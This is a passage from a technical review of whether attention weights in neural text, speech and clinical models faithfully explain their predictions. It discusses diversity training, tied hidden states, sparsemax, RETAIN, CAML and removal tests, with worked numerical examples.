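The 2019 tests were repeated on all three LSTMs. In several datasets, the ordinary LSTM's decision didn't change until a large fraction of its hidden states had been removed, even when the most attended ones were removed first. The decisions of the other two changed after far fewer removals. Shuffling the attention weights often changed the ordinary LSTM's output very little, but it changed the output of the other two substantially.

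The shuffling result follows partly from diversity training itself. If the hidden states have equal lengths, their conicity is the length of their average divided by the length of one state, so minimizing conicity pushes that average towards zero. Averaged over all possible shuffles, each position receives the same weight, so the average context vector is the plain average of the hidden states. After this training, shuffling therefore tends to destroy the context vector, whether or not the original weights were on the right words.

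Comparing attention with the input words gives better evidence, because the training doesn't directly enforce that relationship. The average Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.80 to 0.89 on IMDB, from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon and from 0.16 to 0.70 on the second bAbI task, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate program to pick out a small set of words from which each model could still classify the text. On IMDB, the ordinary LSTM gave these words 47% of its attention and the Diversity LSTM gave them 76%, although the Diversity LSTM's set was smaller (17% of the text against 22%). The improvement is less clear on Amazon, where the share of attention rose only from 35% to 40% while the set grew from 16% to 24% of the text.

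Attention to punctuation also fell sharply. Punctuation marks make up 11.0% of the tokens in the Yelp reviews and received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention, but only 3.1% of the Diversity LSTM's. This fits the idea that ordinary LSTMs store summaries of the text at punctuation marks, though the Diversity LSTM may have learned to store them elsewhere. The Diversity LSTM's heat maps were also more plausible. Fifteen computer science graduates compared them with the ordinary LSTM's, and the majority preferred them for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews and 99.0% of the questions in the first bAbI task.

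High conicity doesn't always make the weights irrelevant. They can still affect the prediction if the hidden states differ in the directions that the output layer uses, which conicity doesn't measure. For example, two hidden states of (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, but an output layer that uses only the second number would give them scores of 1 and −1, so the weights would decide the class. Something similar may happen with the discharge summaries in the diabetes dataset. The diabetes LSTM had a higher conicity than the Amazon one, yet diabetes is the dataset where attention weights have repeatedly proved hard to replace.

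Low conicity doesn't rule out mixing either. Given the phrase "awful film", an encoder could store "film" at position 1 and "awful" at position 2, in vectors at right angles to each other. The output would then depend heavily on the weights, but the heat map would still shade the wrong word.

### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder worked on the link between a hidden state and its word. They argue that nothing in classification training encourages an encoder to keep that link, since the only goal is the right label, and an LSTM is free to discard or overwrite whatever the label doesn't require. They tried four ways of strengthening it in a BiLSTM:

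- joining each word's embedding to its hidden state, so that the attention layer receives both
- adding the embedding to the hidden state (a residual connection)
- penalizing the squared distance between the hidden state and the embedding, which they call tying
- hiding 15% of the words at random and training the encoder to guess them as well as to classify the text, a task known as masked language modelling

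They then replaced the attention weights with equal or shuffled ones, again without retraining. The table shows F1 and the points lost for the unmodified and tied BiLSTMs, both with additive attention.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: F1 | Loss, equal weights | Loss, shuffled | Tied: F1 | Loss, equal weights | Loss, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 3.3 | 14.6 |
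| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 9.8 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 39.7 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 21.6 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 31.4 | 27.6 |

The tied models depend far more on their own attention weights and are almost as accurate. They also mix less by the earlier measure. With all the attention on a single position, the average probability of the predicted class in AG News fell from 0.89 to 0.62, so most words were closer to neutral.

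Simply including the embedding had much less effect. Joining it to the hidden state left the losses on IMDB almost unchanged, at 10.2 points with equal weights and 14.0 with shuffled ones. The residual connection gave similar results, even though it preserved about as much information about the words as tying did. Tutek and Šnajder estimated this by sorting the embeddings and hidden states into clusters and checking how well one cluster predicted the other. Presumably the recurrent part of the vector could still carry information about the rest of the text for the output layer to use. The same caution applies to Gehring and colleagues' convolutional translator, which also adds embeddings to its encoder's output.

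Tutek and Šnajder regard this fragility as an argument for interpretability because fewer alternative weights would give the same output. But some of the largest losses need a different explanation. With equal weights, the tied IMDB model's F1 falls to about 31, while random guessing on this balanced dataset would give about 50, so the model must be assigning most reviews to the same class. When most hidden states are close to neutral, averaging them puts every review near the boundary between the classes, and a small constant bias can push nearly all of them to one side. The loss therefore overstates how much the attention had contributed.

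A model can also be fragile because it relies on irrelevant words. Tutek and Šnajder had no record of which words were relevant in these texts, so they couldn't check for this. They recommend tying or masked language modelling to anyone who wants to interpret attention weights, but they don't claim that either is sufficient. They note that a single bad explanation could have consequences if people base decisions on it.

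### What attention scores learn

Even without mixing, a model has to learn which words to give a large attention weight. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, studied how this happens during training. They mainly analysed a two-class model with dot-product attention and no encoder, so each hidden state is the word's embedding. Each word then has an attention score a_j and a "polarity score" s_j that are the same in every text. The polarity score is the product w · h_j from the three-word example, and the class score of a text is s = Σ α_j s_j.

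The effect of a small increase in one word's attention score follows from the softmax formula:

∂s/∂a_j = α_j (s_j − s)

More attention to a word raises the class score if the word's polarity is above the score of the whole text, and lowers it otherwise. In the three-word example, where s is 0.711, these effects on the class score are −0.41, 0.56 and −0.15. If the text is positive, training will raise the attention score of the second word, which supplied nearly all of the class score, and lower those of the other two. Further training on such texts would therefore tend to correct the misleading heat map.

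Over a whole dataset, these adjustments add up for words that appear mostly in texts of one class and roughly cancel out for neutral words. Sun and Lu conclude that, under suitable settings, words strongly associated with either class get high attention scores. That would explain why heat maps of sentiment classifiers often highlight the adjectives a reader would expect.

This may fail in practice for two reasons. The adjustment is proportional to the word's current weight, so a word with almost no weight gets almost no adjustment. It is also proportional to 1 minus the probability of the correct class, so learning nearly stops once the model is confident in that class, even if the attention is still on the wrong words.

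Sun and Lu identify a further problem with dot-product attention, which can arise when its scaling factor is large. The attention score is a_j = (h_j · V)/λ, where V is a learned vector and λ is the fixed scaling factor. Training moves the embeddings of positive words in the direction of the output layer's vector w, and those of negative words in the opposite direction. If V happens to point partly in the direction of w, this raises the attention scores of positive words and lowers those of negative ones. The desirable effect shrinks with the square of λ and this one only with λ itself, so this one can dominate when λ is large. A heat map would then highlight positive words but not negative ones, even in a bad review that the model classifies correctly. The model can still classify the review correctly because a word with a strongly negative polarity score can affect the output even at a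 modest weight.

The analysis assumes a balanced dataset in which every word is clearly positive, clearly negative or neutral. Sun and Lu say their findings also hold on real datasets where some of these assumptions fail. An LSTM complicates the analysis further, because the hidden state and attention score for "good" differ from text to text.

Tutek and Šnajder also found that dot-product attention is sensitive to its settings. With their software's default starting values, it always ended up giving every word practically the same weight. Shuffling such weights can't change the output, so a researcher who ran only that test might conclude that attention in general doesn't matter, although this layer had simply never learned to single out any words. The weights became informative after they enlarged the starting values.

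### One text or two

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth et al., 2019) attributes the conflicting results to differences between tasks. It argues that attention over a single text acts as a gate the model can do without, while attention in sentence-pair and generation tasks, such as translation, does something the rest of the model can't.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in the formulas. When a classifier has only one text, each word's attention score depends on its hidden state alone, so the exponential of the score is some function g(h_j). The context vector is

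c = Σ_j g(h_j) h_j / Σ_k g(h_k)

When a task has only one text, attention multiplies each hidden state h_j by a number computed from h_j, apart from a denominator shared by all the words. An LSTM's gates can shrink its hidden states, so the encoder could learn to output small vectors at unimportant words. A plain average would then have much the same effect as attention. When the task adds a second text q, such as a question, the multiplier becomes g(h_j, q). An encoder that processes only the first text can't build this multiplier into its hidden states, because which words are important depends on q.

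According to Tutek and Šnajder, Vashishth and colleagues' experiments show that replacing the learned weights of a single-text classifier doesn't affect its performance. Tutek and Šnajder's own shuffling results support this only for short texts. Their unmodified BiLSTM lost 5.0 points on SST and 3.9 on AG News, but 13.4 on IMDB and 22.4 on the anemia summaries. For diabetes, every change to the weights reduced F1 to zero.

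The gate argument concerns what a model could learn to manage without, so these losses don't refute it. On IMDB, the F1 of Wiegreffe and Pinter's BiLSTM fell by only 0.023 when they trained it with equal weights from the start, whereas the F1 of Tutek and Šnajder's model fell by 0.100 when they switched it to equal weights after training.

The gate argument is weaker for long texts. Every number in an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so the encoder can shrink the unimportant states but can't enlarge the important ones beyond that range. In a plain average over 1,900 words, three decisive words can contribute less than 0.2% of the maximum value, while attention could give them nearly all the weight. An encoder without attention can compensate by mixing, which copies the information to many positions. The limit on what a few words can contribute may explain why equal weights reduce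 performance more on the diabetes summaries than on movie reviews, even in models trained with equal weights.

For tasks with two texts, the evidence mostly supports Vashishth and colleagues. Hermann and colleagues' reader did far worse on the CNN questions when they trained it with equal attention weights. Mohankumar and colleagues found that in question answering, removing the most attended hidden states quickly changed even an ordinary LSTM's answer, because the attention was on the answer itself. In paraphrase detection, they had to remove many more states to change the decision. They attribute this to the task, which requires a model to take in both questions in full, so the late change isn't necessarily a fault in the attention. The evidence from shuffling attention weights is also less consistent, since Bibal and colleagues list question answering among the tasks where shuffling changed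 the output of Mohankumar and colleagues' LSTMs little.

A model's dependence on attention comes partly from its architecture. In the model as Mohankumar and colleagues write it, the output depends only on the context vector, which is a weighted sum of the first text's hidden states. The second text, such as a question, can affect the output only by changing the weights. With equal weights, a model of this form would have to give the same answer to "Where is Sandra?" and "Where is John?". Rocktäschel and colleagues' network for sentence pairs has another route between the two sentences, and it lost only 2.6 points of accuracy without attention. The effect of removing attention therefore depends on whether the second text can reach the output another way, as well as on whether the task has two texts.

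A classifier outputs a single label, which every one of the encoder's hidden states can encode, but a translation model has to produce many different words, so it benefits from hidden states that stay distinct. This fits Moradi and colleagues' finding that the last hidden state could rarely replace the others.

Yet even when a model needs its attention weights, they may highlight misleading words. In Mohankumar and colleagues' ordinary LSTMs, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 for IMDB reviews but only 0.19 for paraphrases and 0.16 for the second bAbI task. Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM also had some of its lowest correlations on questions.

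Mixing probably accounts for part of this, because a model can't answer these questions one word at a time. On the first bAbI task, the word-by-word model was right 42% of the time and the LSTM 99%. If a story says that John went to the kitchen and "Sandra travelled to the garden", the model has to find the place that goes with Sandra. It can if the hidden state at "garden" also records who went there. The model may then attend to "garden" and be unable to answer without it, but the heat map won't show that the answer depended on the word "Sandra".

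## Can attention over time be read as the reason for a prediction?

In temporal attention, the input positions are points in time, such as audio frames, hospital visits or sensor readings. The attention weights are easiest to check in speech recognition, because the output should follow the order of the input and people can mark when each sound was spoken.

### From audio frames to phonemes

In *Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition* (2015), Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues adapted the 2014 translation network to recognize phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. Their encoder has three recurrent layers that process the recording in both directions, and it produces one hidden state for each audio frame, a short slice of the recording. The decoder outputs one phoneme at a time, so the alignment matrix has a row for each phoneme and a column for each frame.

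Speakers produce phonemes in the order a transcript lists them, so the large weights should move steadily from left to right and form a diagonal. Additive attention doesn't enforce this. It scores each hidden state by its content, so two similar sounds in one recording can get similar scores. *End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) describes an earlier system with a training penalty that encouraged the attention to move forward, which makes a diagonal from that system less informative.

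Chorowski and colleagues were surprised to find that their basic network learned the diagonal without such help. In the recording they plotted, it did not confuse the occurrences of a repeated sequence of sounds. The weights tended to fall near the start of a phoneme or slightly before it. As with the shifted German-English matrix, the cause may be that information about a sound is stored in a neighbouring hidden state.

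Breaks in the diagonal can reveal faults. If the weights jump over part of the recording, the decoder has probably skipped some speech, and if they go back, it may be repeating itself. To provoke such faults, Chorowski and colleagues joined up to 15 recordings and made the decoder output the correct phonemes. They counted an alignment as correct if 90% of the weight fell within the phoneme's marked time or the 20 frames on either side. On sequences too long for it, the basic network aligned about 40 phonemes, jumped to the end of the recording, and then cycled over the last ten. The researchers concluded that it had learned to track its approximate position, but only up to the lengths in its training data.

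A second network also used the previous row of weights when it computed the next one. It aligned sequences of up to 200 phonemes, but when it failed, no particular frames stood out for any phoneme. Chorowski and colleagues suspected that small weights on thousands of irrelevant frames were adding noise to the context vector, so they sharpened the weights, for example by keeping only the largest ones. This helped the second network find proper alignments but had little effect on the first.

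The matrices were useful because they distinguished two faults that would both have appeared as a high error rate. Changing the weights largely removed the second fault, which supports its diagnosis beyond visual inspection of the matrices.

On recordings of ordinary length, the same intervention shows how many frames the decoder needs. The table gives the percentage of phonemes the networks got wrong on the test set. The third network has a modified softmax that spreads the weights more evenly.

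| Network | All weights | Ten largest weights | Largest weight only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18.7% | 18.7% | 20.2% |
| With previous weights | 18.0% | 17.9% | 22.3% |
| With previous weights and smoothing | 17.6% | 18.7% | 24.7% |

Ten frames out of several hundred were nearly always enough for the decoder, and the basic network lost little even with one. The heavily weighted hidden states evidently contained what the decoder needed. But each of them can depend on the whole recording, so the sound in those ten frames may not have been enough on its own.

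A perfect diagonal also leaves most errors unexplained. If the network transcribes "bat" as "pat", the first row of the matrix is the same as it would have been for "b", because the network computes the weights before it chooses the letter, as in translation. The row can show that the decoder was using the right part of the recording, but not whether the encoder represented the sound badly or the decoder was biased toward "p" at the start of an utterance.

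Similar reasoning applies to speech synthesis, where the input is text and the output is audio. A forward jump in the attention diagonal would suggest that the model skipped a word, and a jump back would suggest that it repeated one, but a smooth diagonal would not explain why it mispronounced a word.

### A matrix that ran backwards

Even using attention to find faults requires each hidden state to describe its own moment in the recording. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension*, found a speech recognizer in which this was false. Its decoder is an LSTM, but its encoder is a Conformer, which combines convolution with self-attention (attention among the encoder's own positions). In 12 of 13 training runs with different random seeds, the decoder's attention moved from the end of the recording to the beginning.

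The encoder had reversed the order of the information. Its self-attention copied information from the start of the recording into the last positions, and in the tenth of its twelve blocks this information outweighed what was originally at each position. The decoder then found the first word at the end of the sequence. The best reversed model still transcribed fairly well, with 6.8% of words wrong on the harder development recordings, compared with 5.8% for a model that kept the order. Other reversed models had error rates of up to 21.6%.

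Anyone who took the attention matrix literally would conclude that the first word of the transcript came from the last sounds in the recording. Schmitt and colleagues recovered the true order by calculating how strongly the probability of each output depended on each input frame. The resulting word centres differed from those of an older type of speech recognizer by an average of 53 milliseconds in a reversed model and 43 milliseconds in a normal one.

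The reversal happened in the self-attention, which BiLSTMs don't have, so it is not evidence that a recurrent encoder would do the same. Adding a second training objective that requires the encoder's output to stay in order prevented the reversal every time. But the case shows that a matrix can be perfectly regular even when its time axis is mislabeled.

### RETAIN and the contribution of a diagnosis

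In medical records, the positions are often visits to a doctor, and no one can say in advance which visits a prediction should depend on. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) presents a recurrent model for such records that avoids mixing information between positions. Its main task was to predict heart failure from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded over the previous 18 months.

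Unlike a BiLSTM classifier, RETAIN uses recurrent networks only to compute the weights, not the vectors that they multiply. The vector for visit j is a plain sum of the embeddings of the codes recorded at that visit:

v_j = Σ_k e_k

A first recurrent network gives each visit an attention weight α_j, and these weights sum to 1. A second gives each visit a vector β_j, which has one number between −1 and 1 for every entry of v_j. (Choi and colleagues call this a second kind of attention, but its numbers can be negative and don't sum to 1.) The context vector is

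c = Σ_j α_j (β_j ⊙ v_j)

where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. A linear layer with vector w turns c into a score for heart failure. Since every step after the weights is linear, the score splits into one part for each code k at each visit j, plus a constant:

contribution of code k at visit j = α_j w · (β_j ⊙ e_k)

Suppose a patient has two visits, each embedding has two entries, and w is (1, 1), so the score is the sum of the entries.

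| Visit | Attention weight α | β | Code | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.3 | (0.9, 0.5) | Heart valve disease | (3, 1) | 0.3 × (2.7 + 0.5) = 0.96 |
| June | 0.7 | (0.2, 0.5) | Irregular heartbeat | (2, 1) | 0.7 × (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.63 |
| June | 0.7 | (0.2, 0.5) | Anticoagulant | (1, −2) | 0.7 × (0.2 − 1.0) = −0.56 |

The June visit has 70% of the attention but contributes only 0.07 to a score of 1.03, because the contributions of its two codes nearly cancel out. The March visit contributes the other 0.96. Under Choi and colleagues' formula, the visit with the largest attention weight α need not contribute most to the prediction, although they write that using the largest α to find the visits that contribute is "straightforward".

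The formula improves on a heat map because it accounts for direction and assigns a number to each code. One important limit is that Choi and colleagues hold α and β fixed when they calculate a contribution, although both depend on the codes.

The two recurrent networks start with the latest visit and work backwards, so a code from June can affect the weights for March. Removing a code from the record can therefore change the score by much more than that code's contribution. Suppose that without the irregular heartbeat in June, the first entry of β for March would be 0.4 instead of 0.9, with everything else unchanged. The contribution of heart valve disease would fall from 0.96 to 0.51, and the score would fall from 1.03 to −0.05. The score would drop by 1.08, although the irregular heartbeat's contribution under the formula is only 0.63.

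This also happens in the one patient whose record Choi and colleagues analyse in detail. The patient had skin problems at first and heart problems later, and the model estimated a 24.7% risk of heart failure. The skin codes contributed little to this estimate, while the recent heart codes contributed a lot. When the researchers added two heart drugs to the record, the estimate fell to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions and also reduced the contributions of heart valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit.

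Choi and colleagues also reversed the order of the visits, and the estimated risk fell to 9.0%. Both changes directly alter the input, so they show that the model uses the order of events and responds to the drugs. They don't support the further suggestion that proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk. The experiment changed only the patient's record, and the model learned from patients whose doctors had decided who should get which drug.

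RETAIN's design did not reduce accuracy on this task. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random patient with heart failure above a random patient without) was 0.871, the same as an ordinary two-layer recurrent network's and well above logistic regression's 0.790. A simpler version with mixed hidden states and one weight per visit scored 0.872. The evidence that the contributions are good explanations is much weaker because it comes from a single patient.

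### A physician's ratings

Hospitals summarize each stay in a written note and label it with standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) introduced CAML, a convolutional model that assigns these codes automatically. (Wiegreffe later co-wrote the reply to Jain and Wallace.) The training notes average 1,485 words and 16 codes each, out of 8,922 possible codes.

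The model has a single convolutional layer of width 10, so each hidden state h_n depends on only ten neighbouring words. Every code ℓ has its own attention vector u_ℓ and its own output vector β_ℓ (unrelated to RETAIN's β):

α_ℓ = softmax(u_ℓ · h_1, ..., u_ℓ · h_N)

score for code ℓ = β_ℓ · Σ_n α_ℓn h_n + b_ℓ

Each note therefore has a separate heat map for each code, and the map for pneumonia can highlight a different passage from the map for a broken hip. This removes a weakness of ordinary classifiers, whose weights are the same for every class. Attention also improved the predictions. The model's F1 score over all pairs of notes and codes was 0.539, against 0.419 for a convolutional network that kept only the largest value of each feature and 0.417 for a bidirectional recurrent network.

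To evaluate the explanations, the researchers showed a physician the passage that CAML weighted most for a code, along with passages chosen by three other methods. The physician didn't know which method had chosen which passage and marked those that were informative or highly informative about the code. The physician marked more of CAML's passages as highly informative than any other method's.

In one of the published examples, for systolic heart failure, CAML selected a passage about a leaking mitral valve, which the physician did not mark as informative. Logistic regression selected one that mentions "systolic dysfunction", which the physician marked as highly informative. These marks don't take into account whether the leaking valve led to CAML's prediction. If it did, the unmarked passage was the faithful explanation of that prediction.

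The ratings therefore measure whether a passage would help a doctor justify the code, which is a form of plausibility. One of the competing methods, for example, ranks passages by cosine similarity, presumably to the code's official description, so it could get good ratings even if no model had made a prediction. A hospital coder who has to check a suggested code against a long note may want this kind of help.

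*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) makes a similar distinction about a variant of CAML. It says no one can understand the model's six million parameters individually, but accepts that attention gives some insight by showing which regions of the note got more weight. CAML's linear output layer would allow a more direct answer, because each passage's exact contribution to the score is α_ℓn (β_ℓ · h_n).

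### Tests on clinical notes

The physician's ratings did not settle the question of faithfulness, which *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* examined in other models of hospital notes. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace trained classifiers for five tasks: predicting return to hospital within 30 days, death within a year, complications after hip surgery, and complications after knee surgery, and identifying which of 25 conditions a patient had. The texts average between 2,600 and 3,900 words.

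Adding attention raised the LSTM's AUC from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for death within a year. These scores are about the same as those of a logistic regression that ignores word order (0.70 and 0.82).

Across tasks and classes, the average Kendall's τ between attention and gradient importance ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the BiLSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 for an encoder that processes each word separately. The higher range is consistent with the earlier comparison of encoders.

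The researchers also repeated Jain and Wallace's two tests with alternative weights. In most cases the predictions hardly changed, whether the encoder was recurrent, convolutional or word-by-word. In one published example, very different weights changed the output from 0.694 to 0.699.

A finding that holds in "most cases" may not hold for patients with complications, who matter most here. In the knee surgery test data, 582 patients had no complications and 48 did, so predictions could depend heavily on attention for every patient with complications and still be unaffected by it in over 90% of cases. Jain and Wallace's earlier diabetes data showed this kind of difference between positive and negative patients.

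In a third, new experiment, the researchers took the absolute value of the logistic regression's coefficient for each word and passed these values through a softmax to get attention weights. A word's score is then the same in every note, and anyone can look it up. They put these weights into the trained BiLSTM without retraining it, and also trained new BiLSTMs that used them from the start.

| Task | Learned weights | Coefficient weights, no retraining | Coefficient weights in training |
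|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Conditions | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The figures are AUCs. The substitute weights did nearly as well as the learned ones, although the two sets often differed considerably. The paper treats this as another reason not to interpret attention weights. The result is also compatible with a more favourable view of them, because the coefficients pick out words that are informative across all patients. The experiment therefore shows only that the model can work with another sensible choice of words. Still, it suggests that the details of a learned heat map are a poor guide to an individual patient, since a fixed list of words would have worked almost as well.

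The paper warns that misleading reasons for a prediction may be particularly harmful in medicine and concludes that treating attention weights as explanations is "unwarranted".

### Masking and removal tests in 2026

Researchers now use the 2019 tests to check new models, including some that are neither recurrent nor convolutional. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) forecasts measurements such as heart rate and blood lactate, which hospitals take at irregular intervals. For each variable, the model keeps the latest value, the time since it was measured, and its recent rate of change. Dot-product attention then combines the variables, so each input position is a variable rather than a moment, but the elapsed times determine the weights.

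They tested these weights on intensive-care data by erasing some of them at the attention layer. Erasing the three largest weights raised the average squared error of the forecasts by 0.0417, from a usual level of about 0.002. Erasing the three smallest changed the error by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

The first result is good evidence that the model needs its most attended variables. The second is almost guaranteed, because removing a weight close to zero can hardly change a weighted sum. Joshi and Hauskrecht, unlike Serrano and Smith, report no comparison with random items or a gradient ranking, so their test can't show whether attention correctly ranks the variables between the most and least attended. The effect of removing the top three also varied greatly. For blood oxygen saturation, the error rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996, but for troponin I, a marker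 of heart damage, it rose only from 0.064 to 0.076.

Weights that pass the test can still be misinterpreted. In Joshi and Hauskrecht's formulas, the weights depend only on which variable the model is forecasting, which variables the hospital has measured, and how long ago. Two patients with the same measurement times would therefore get the same weights, even if one had high lactate and the other had normal lactate. Joshi and Hauskrecht discuss a patient with very high lactate, for whom the largest weight was on bicarbonate (0.22), and explain this by the link between lactate and the blood's acid balance. The weights may reflect a general relationship between the two substances, but they can't be a response to this patient's high lactate.

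Most of the forecast also bypasses attention. The model starts from the latest lactate value, 16.96, and adds corrections of 4.13 and 0.24 from its two attention branches to reach 21.33. The attention weights can help explain only these corrections.

Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, tested a detector of synthetic speech and replayed recordings of a real speaker, and got opposite results in two settings. The detector processes the audio with WavLM, a large transformer trained on speech, and averages the output of each of 13 layers over the whole recording. Six groups of conventional acoustic measurements then attend to these layers. The map of weights has a row for each group and a column for each layer, but no time axis, because the outputs were already averaged over time.

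Won removed one layer at a time from the attention component and recorded how much the error rate rose. For replayed recordings, removing layers with more attention tended to raise the error rate more (rank correlation 0.62, p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero (−0.28, p = 0.35). When Won resampled the recordings, the same cell of the attention map ranked highest in all 200 samples, so a map can evidently be stable without being faithful.

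Another experiment suggests why the two settings differ. When Won switched off the whole attention component, the error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed recordings but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech. The detector also has a route from WavLM to the output that bypasses attention, and this route alone did better on synthetic speech. A map of the attention weights could therefore hardly explain the detector's correct decisions on synthetic speech, since it makes them more reliably without attention.

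Both correlations rest on only 13 layers. By a standard approximation, the true correlation behind the measured 0.62 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Won adds that neighbouring layers contain similar information, so the effect of removing one may understate its importance. Won also says that the result for synthetic speech may reflect a test that is not sensitive enough, rather than unfaithful attention.

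Won's method of removing a layer raises a further doubt, because it replaces the layer's vector with zeros before the model computes its scores. As the formula is written, the layer then gets a score of zero, but the softmax still assigns it some weight, so the weights on the remaining layers sum to less than one. Serrano and Smith avoided this problem by rescaling the remaining weights.

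## Can attention be made a better explanation, and do other methods do better?

Attention weights often mislead because they fall on hidden states that also carry information about other words. One way to address this mixing is to train an LSTM to keep its hidden states distinct from one another, or close to their own words. Other proposals leave the encoder unchanged and either change the attention weights or limit which words the model can use. Some researchers would instead calculate each word's importance without using attention.

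### Weights of exactly zero

A softmax gives every word some weight, so the heat map of a long review has a faint tail of words that may or may not matter. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, can give a word a weight of exactly zero. Among all sets of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, it picks the set closest to the raw scores. In practice this means subtracting the same number from every score and replacing negative results with zero. The number has to be the one that makes the remaining weights sum to 1, which is 0.3 in this example:

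| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Softmax weight | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Score minus 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Sparsemax weight | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

If only the context vector reaches the output layer, a weight of zero guarantees that the hidden state at that position contributed nothing. Softmax doesn't provide this guarantee because its weights are never exactly zero. Even with a weight of zero, the word at that position may still have affected the output through the hidden states at neighbouring positions.

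In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention weights identify the influential words. They trained BiLSTMs and transformers on IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups. For each hidden state, they used gradients to measure how much each word affected it, and calculated how evenly this influence was spread, from 0 (one word has all of it) to 1 (every word has the same share). For the BiLSTM on IMDB, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. In a 179-word review, about 40 equally influential words would produce a value of 0.71. So a reader who knows that only three hidden states had any weight still doesn't know which words the model used.

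They also found that, on IMDB, the correlation between attention and the importance of the input words fell as they made the weights sparser. Part of this fall may come from the measure, a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties, because all the words with zero weight are tied. If attention gave weight to only the five most important words of a 179-word review, and ranked them correctly, this τ would still be only about 0.24, lower than the 0.37 that Jain and Wallace found for ordinary attention on IMDB.

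Meister and colleagues also write that importance spreads over more words as attention gets sparser, but their table shows negative correlations between sparsity and spread, which would mean the opposite, so this result is hard to use. They acknowledge that Treviso and Martins (2020), using a different measure, found sparse attention helpful for explaining decisions. The measurements of the hidden states are firmer evidence, and they give little reason to think that sparsity undoes the encoder's mixing. Meister and colleagues suspect that it may even lead the encoder to mix more.

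Bibal and colleagues contrast this with Tutek and Šnajder's training methods, which did seem to make attention more faithful. The difference makes sense because those methods act on the hidden states, while sparsemax acts only on the weights.

### Selecting words before predicting

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) trains two networks. One reads the whole text and selects some of the words, and the other predicts the label from those words alone, so it can't use a word that it never receives. The paper calls the selected words a rationale, which must be short and sufficient for the prediction. The training data doesn't mark which words to select, so the two networks have to learn together from the labels.

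*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) describes a version that uses both a recurrent and a convolutional network. A BiLSTM gives each word a probability of being selected, and a convolutional classifier processes the selected words in windows of 3, 5 and 7.

Joint training is difficult because a word is either in or out, and gradients can't pass through a yes-or-no choice. The 2016 design gets around this by sampling selections and learning from how well each one worked. According to Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, the results of such training vary a lot and depend heavily on its settings. (The team consisted of Jain and Wallace and their two critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter.) They proposed training the parts separately:

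1. Train an ordinary model on the full texts and use it to score every word, for example by attention or gradients.
2. Keep the k words with the highest scores, or the run of k consecutive words with the highest total.
3. Train a new classifier that receives only the words kept in step 2.

The kept words made up 10% to 30% of the text, depending on the dataset. Jain and colleagues report that their classifiers predicted labels better than jointly trained ones. All their models used BERT, so the accuracy may not carry over to a BiLSTM, but with any network the final classifier is guaranteed to receive only the kept words.

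The scores in step 1 don't have to be faithful. Even if attention selects words for a bad reason, the final classifier still receives only those words. Attention can therefore be useful here even if every criticism of it from 2019 is right.

The guarantee covers only the tokens that were left out. The movie reviews in one of their datasets average 728 tokens, and 30% of that is about 218. A reader can rule out the other 510 tokens but can't tell which of the 218 the final classifier relied on, because it is as opaque as any other. It may have used only ten of them.

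The rationale also doesn't explain why the first network chose those words. That network read the whole text, so its choice can carry information beyond the words themselves. If it selected a full stop from every negative review and a comma from every positive one, the classifier could be right every time, but the rationale would be only a punctuation mark. Bastings and Filippova mention a broadly similar weakness, which they call "trojans". Joint training could directly reward such a code. Separate training doesn't, but it can't rule one out, because an LSTM may store a summary at the full stop and attend to it mostly in negative reviews.

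A hospital that already uses a BiLSTM would also have to replace it, because the rationale explains only the new classifier.

### Rescaling attention with a score for each word

George Chrysostomou and Nikolaos Aletras keep attention but add a score s for each word in the vocabulary, as they describe in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. The score is the same in every text. The context vector becomes

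c = Σ_i α_i s_i h_i

where α_i depends on the context and s_i on the word alone. In the simplest of their three versions, s_i is a learned number for the word multiplied by the sum of the entries in its embedding. The idea comes from bag-of-words models, which ignore word order and give each word a fixed weight. They hoped that it would make the context vector depend less on information from other words.

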